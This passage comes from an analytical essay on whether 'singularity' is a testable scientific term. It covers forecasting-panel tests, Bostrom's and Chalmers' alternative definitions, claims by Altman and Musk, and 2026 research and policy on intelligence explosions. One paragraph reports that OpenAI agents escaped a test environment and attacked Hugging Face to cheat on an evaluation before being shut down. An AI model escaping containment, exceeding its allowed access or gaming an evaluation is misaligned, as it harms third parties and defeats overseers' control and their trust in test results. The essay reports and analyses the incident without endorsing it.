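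Both groups are also forecasting when a certain kind of AI will arrive, whereas Vinge's claim was about what people could foresee beyond that point. Whether the groups agree on the date therefore doesn't test his claim.

### Telling a horizon from a disagreement

Forecasters who have reached the limit of what can be predicted may still agree with one another. Competent meteorologists forecasting a year ahead all give roughly the seasonal average, because none of them knows anything more. A wide spread of forecasts usually means that people trust different models or evidence. It can also mean that they have no shared base rate, as with the arrival of AGI, so the spread alone does not show whether they have reached that limit.

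A simple identity separates disagreement from shared ignorance. If several people give probabilities for an event, and the event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

average squared error = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average forecast is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09, and the variance of their forecasts is 0.04. If both had said 0.5, the variance would be zero and the squared error of the average forecast would be 0.25.

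Ordinary disagreement increases the variance of forecasts, while a horizon increases the error of the average forecast until it is no better than the base rate. Researchers could therefore ask a panel questions every year, with the same lead time, and track the variance and the average forecast's error separately as AI systems improve. For events that happen half the time, forecasting the base rate gives an error of 0.25. If the error of the panel's average forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.15 and then to 0.25, the panel would no longer be predicting better than the base rate, even if its members agreed closely.

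The questions would have to stay comparable. Researchers usually replace a benchmark with a harder one once models solve it, so a change in the panel's accuracy might only reflect a change in the questions. The panel would also need to answer without help from AI, since Vinge's claim is about unaided human minds.

Faster progress would make forecasts at a fixed lead time less accurate even if there were no wall. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a one-year forecast covered about 1.7 doublings, but at four months per doubling it covers three. Researchers would therefore need to compare one-year forecasts from the slower period with roughly seven-month forecasts from the faster one, since both cover about 1.7 doublings. If the two were equally accurate, speed alone would explain the loss of accuracy, as Hanson's analysis suggests.

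If Vinge is right, forecasts should lose more accuracy on questions that the machines' decisions help settle, such as which drugs reach clinical trials, than on questions those decisions hardly affect, such as the number of births in Japan next year. The second kind would serve as a control, because a war or an epidemic would probably make both kinds harder to forecast.

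## Whether to define the term, replace it or drop it

A forecasting panel could test Vinge's claim only after someone had listed the questions and defined what would count as the machines' arrival. Whether evidence could refute other claims about a "singularity" also depends on what people add to the word, and some people add nothing.

### Four tests for a scientific term

A term that makes a scientific claim should meet four conditions:

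- It names a stated quantity or event. Otherwise two people can accept the same sentence and expect different futures.
- Some observation would count against the claim. Von Foerster's doomsday date met this condition, which is why people know that the forecast failed.
- Independent observers would agree whether the event had happened. If only believers can detect it, their reports can't settle the matter for anyone else.
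- It says something that existing terms do not. A new name for an old idea makes people think they have found something new.

Observers can agree on whether a term applies without having a perfect definition of it. Biologists have argued for generations about what a species is, but they rarely disagree about whether lions and tigers are different species.

| Use of "singularity" | Quantity or event | Contrary observation | Agreement among observers | Anything new |
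|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite growth at a date | Yes, once someone names the quantity | The growth rate stops rising | Yes, about the growth before the date | Yes, exponential growth has no such date |
| Intelligence explosion | Partly, since intelligence has no agreed unit | Automated research fails to speed up progress | Partly, depending on the measure | No, Good had already named it |
| Failure of prediction | Only with a list of questions | Forecasts stay accurate | Yes, if someone scores the forecasts | Only if one event causes the failure |
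| Merger of humans and machines in 2045 | The date is clear, the merger is not | No merger by the end of 2045 | About computing power, but not about the merger | Yes, the combination of date and merger |

The literal use of "singularity" is the most scientifically meaningful, although hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. Observers can check whether a growth rate keeps rising in inverse proportion to the time left before the predicted date, even though they could never measure an infinity. An intelligence explosion is also testable if someone states how fast it should go. Calling it a singularity associates it with infinity without adding anything observable.

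Kurzweil's forecast gives an exact year, 2045, for a vaguely defined event, the merging of people with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He put a brain at 10^16 calculations per second and assumed 10^10 people, which gives 10^26 for humanity and 10^35 for the machines. Engineers could measure whether machines had reached that capacity, but this would not show that people had merged with them. A patient whose brain implant moves a cursor has joined a machine in one sense, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice all day has in another. There is no agreed rule for deciding whether either counts as a merger.

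Kurzweil's claim about a merger in 2045 would be a proper forecast if it came with a list of conditions like the one he agreed to for a bet in 2002. He bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges converse in writing with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The two men agreed on three judges, three human competitors and two-hour interviews, and the machine has to fool at least two of the judges.

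### Replacing the word

Dvorsky and Naam agreed to retire the word, and Dvorsky suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" and "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies" as replacements. The first at least names a process. The second describes a population of competing programs but doesn't specify what would have to happen or when, so a more descriptive name can be just as hard to test.

Nick Bostrom also dropped the word in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He complained that people had used it confusedly in many senses and that it had taken on almost millenarian associations with technological utopia. Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without it.

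Bostrom used separate terms instead of "singularity". He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He called the passage from human-level machines to superintelligence the "takeoff", which is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. With these terms, Naam can say exactly what he believes, that superintelligence is possible and a fast takeoff is not, without first having to dispute the question of whether he believes in the singularity.

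Bostrom's terms still leave room for judgement. Two observers could disagree about whether a system that excels at mathematics and fails at plumbing covers "virtually all domains of interest". But they could identify their disagreement by listing the domains.

### Keeping it with a definition

The philosopher David Chalmers kept the word in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He used the word only in a sense between these two, which he considered the core one. In that sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

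Chalmers then defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as a human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that.

These time limits make his argument refutable, though only slowly. If AI+ existed for a century without any sign of AI++, the last step would be doubtful. But Chalmers says each step holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. That exception is reasonable as long as people can recognise a defeater independently. If the only evidence for one is that AI++ has not arrived, the argument becomes impossible to refute.

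He also answered critics who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. The argument needs only some capacity G such that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at building systems with still more. Skill at designing learning programs might be such a capacity. Researchers could then ask whether systems that are 10% better at it build successors that are at least another 10% better, and whether abilities that people care about, such as curing diseases, rise along with G. The answers might differ, since a machine could become excellent at designing learning programs but remain mediocre at medicine.

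Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart gave the volume they edited a plural title, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). They wanted contributors to turn a popular idea into coherent conjectures that evidence could refute, and they printed critical replies after many of the chapters. Their introduction distinguished a scenario in which machines become superintelligent and leave people behind from one in which people use technology to change themselves into something no longer quite human. The editors found the themes of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in both.

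The plural is useful because evidence for one hypothesis may have no bearing on another. If brain implants never do more than restore lost movement, Kurzweil's merger looks unlikely, but we learn nothing about self-improving software.

Once defined, the singularity hypothesis has enough content for people to argue about it with evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad defines it and then uses evidence about growth to argue against it. For instance, doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Anyone who thinks AI research is different can reply with other data.

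Thorstad's definition still has a flaw inherited from the people he was criticising, because "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human requires a scale on which intelligence can be multiplied. IQ is not such a scale. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually count 15 points as one standard deviation, so someone who scores 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 100. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports a claim with the same problem, made in November 2026 by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine can do a thousand times as many calculations or finish a task in a thousandth of the time, but nobody has said what it would mean for it to be a thousand times as good a historian.

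In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the general process an intelligence explosion and uses "singular growth" only for the case that reaches infinity. He can therefore take intelligence explosions seriously while doubting singular growth.

### Informal names in physics

Someone who likes the metaphor can reply that physics has many misleading names. A "black hole" is not a hole, and "big bang" suggests an explosion at some place in empty space, which is not what the theory describes. The astronomer Fred Hoyle introduced "big bang" in a BBC radio talk in 1949 while explaining why he preferred a universe without a beginning. In 1993 the magazine *Sky & Telescope* held a contest to replace the name, and the judges rejected all 13,000-plus entries.

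These names do little harm because physicists calculate with the equations behind them. Whatever the big bang is called, its equations imply that helium should make up about a quarter of the universe's ordinary matter by mass, and that faint radiation from the early universe should still fill the sky. Astronomers found that radiation in 1965.

We can do the same exercise with "singularity." Without the word, Solomonoff's model still has its series of doublings, and Vinge's 1993 definition still contains the claim that existing models will fail, though that claim needs a list of the models. Removing the word from "we are in the singularity" leaves no claim.

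The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "willing to accept the terminology" for the sake of argument. When a reader of his *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) objected that exponential growth never reaches a singularity, Aaronson answered that Kurzweil seemed to expect a series of exponential explosions, each much shorter than the one before, which might well lead to a literal singularity. He thought Kurzweil's mistake was extreme optimism about technology, not his choice of word. Both men accepted the term and still made forecasts that could turn out wrong. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia, which most forecasters would now call far too long.

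### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same elements in both: people feel alienated in the present world, a perfect world is about to replace it, and they will receive new bodies to live there. In the ancient texts God raises the dead in purified bodies, while in Moravec's books people copy their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that these promises help robotics and AI win prestige and money.

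The comparison fits Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines, which includes an escape from death. It fits Good's argument much less well, because that argument is about who designs the next machine and doesn't involve eternal life.

A belief's resemblance to religion, even where it is real, does not show that the belief is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the big bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of a creation. Despite that resemblance, the radiation that astronomers found in 1965 was strong evidence for the theory. Aaronson similarly thought that what he called the "Singulatarian religion" deserved an answer, because nothing in it contradicts the known laws of physics.

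Geraci's comparison is better evidence about the believers. Many people would like to live forever, and they might expect technology to make that possible even if the data didn't support it. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and an outsider has to examine their arguments instead of counting how many of them are convinced.

### What Altman and Musk claim

By 2025, heads of AI companies were using "singularity" to describe the present. In June of that year, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nobody would notice crossing a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor lets Altman maintain his claim even if nothing special seems to have happened. He himself thought the change was much less weird than it should have been.

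Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman did write of "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", by which he meant that researchers use AI tools to build better AI. They do, but engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades.

His description of the curve is even harder to contradict. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Every point on an exponential curve fits this description, so by the same standard people in 1900 were also in the singularity.

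Some of his forecasts are more specific. He expected systems "that can figure out novel insights" in 2026. This seems to have come true, if one trusts OpenAI's claim, reported in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), that its model Astra solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He also wrote that useful robots "may" arrive in 2027, which no outcome can refute. His most testable forecast is that the rate of technological progress will keep accelerating. If the index on which METR measured Anthropic's progress gained no more in 2028 than in 2026, that would be evidence against it.

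In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). OpenAI agents had just escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

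Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has announced the singularity several times. In January 2026, according to LaPresse (2026), he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". In February, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reported that he saw its beginning in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In July he wrote that "We are in the Singularity". On 22 November, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, he wrote: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". These repeated announcements fit poorly with his description of a point of no return. His earlier predictions of human-level AI, by contrast, were specific enough to be proved wrong. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted it for 2025 and moved the date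 to 2026 when it did not appear.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, prompted the November post. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced two days earlier that he and Claude had proved it. Giella reported on 23 November that nobody had checked the proof. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described a proof of the hypothesis as machine-verified, meaning software had checked it.

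Even people who accepted the achievement drew different conclusions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a task most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes a reader's retort that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. According to VentureBeat, AI had clearly crossed a threshold, but a "post-human Singularity" had not begun because people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

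LeCun's objection is weaker than it looks if superintelligence concerns only intellectual work, since driving mostly requires perception and control. But Musk's evidence is weaker still, because it is a single proof in one field, and people helped with it.

What would show that Altman or Musk is wrong depends on which meaning they accept:

| Meaning of "we are in the singularity" | What would show it false |
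|---|---|
| Machines are speeding up their own development (Axios) | AI tools turn out to give AI researchers no net help |
| We have passed a point of no return (Musk) | Companies or governments stop progress for years, or reverse it |
| An AI sets its own goals and sustains itself (Jackson) | People still choose the goals and can shut it down |
| Nobody can foresee what comes next (Vinge) | Forecasts remain as accurate as before |

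In the Axios sense, the claim is modest and probably true, given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. In Jackson's sense, the Hugging Face attack does not support it. In the sense of a point of no return, the claim is unsettled. OpenAI withdrew the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety (최, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*), but one company holding back one model does not show that anyone could stop the whole industry. Altman can hardly be using Vinge's sense, because his essay makes many predictions about the 2030s.

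Other leaders use more cautious terms. According to Axios, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are "in the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", the only one of these phrases that names a kind of growth.

### The words of researchers and governments

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper uses Good's term "intelligence explosion" and defines it as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less.

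They also attached numbers to it, which 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* summarises in Chinese. The most important is r, the return on research effort. Like the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation, r has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Past data from three areas of AI research put r between about 1.2 and 1.9. If machines did all the research and r stayed in that range, progress might become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

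Observers could check each condition of that claim. The estimate would be wrong if machines had taken over the research completely and r was still above 1.2, but the pace had only doubled after several years. InfoCom reports that the researchers want governments to make companies disclose how much of their research is automated and how fast they are progressing, and observers would need those figures for the check. The researchers also concede that hardware shortages, tasks that are hard to automate or falling returns could prevent the explosion altogether.

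But their definition covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months is slightly more than twice the normal pace, and five years in one month is sixty times the normal pace. Economists also use "explosive" differently. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* calls growth explosive when it is faster than exponential. If exponential AI progress sped up tenfold and then continued at the new rate, it would compress years of progress into months without being explosive in this sense. An economy whose growth rate rose by a hundredth of a percentage point a year would have explosive growth, but the change would be too slow for people to notice. "Intelligence explosion" therefore needs a stated speed as much as "singularity" does.

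The US government chose a different term the day after the researchers published. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives, including Musk and Amodei, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump explained that "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. In an executive order the same day, he told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. He also asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, so agencies were to start using the term before the government had defined it.

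If agencies use "super intelligence" for everything they used to call AI, federal documents will apply the term to both a spam filter and a machine that outperforms every living physicist. Bostrom's replacement for "singularity" will then no longer distinguish the two. The accord does not depend on that distinction. Its signatories promise to monitor their models for risks such as hacking and biological threats, and to let outside auditors examine the controls. An auditor can determine whether a model has broken into someone's computer without deciding whether superintelligence has arrived.
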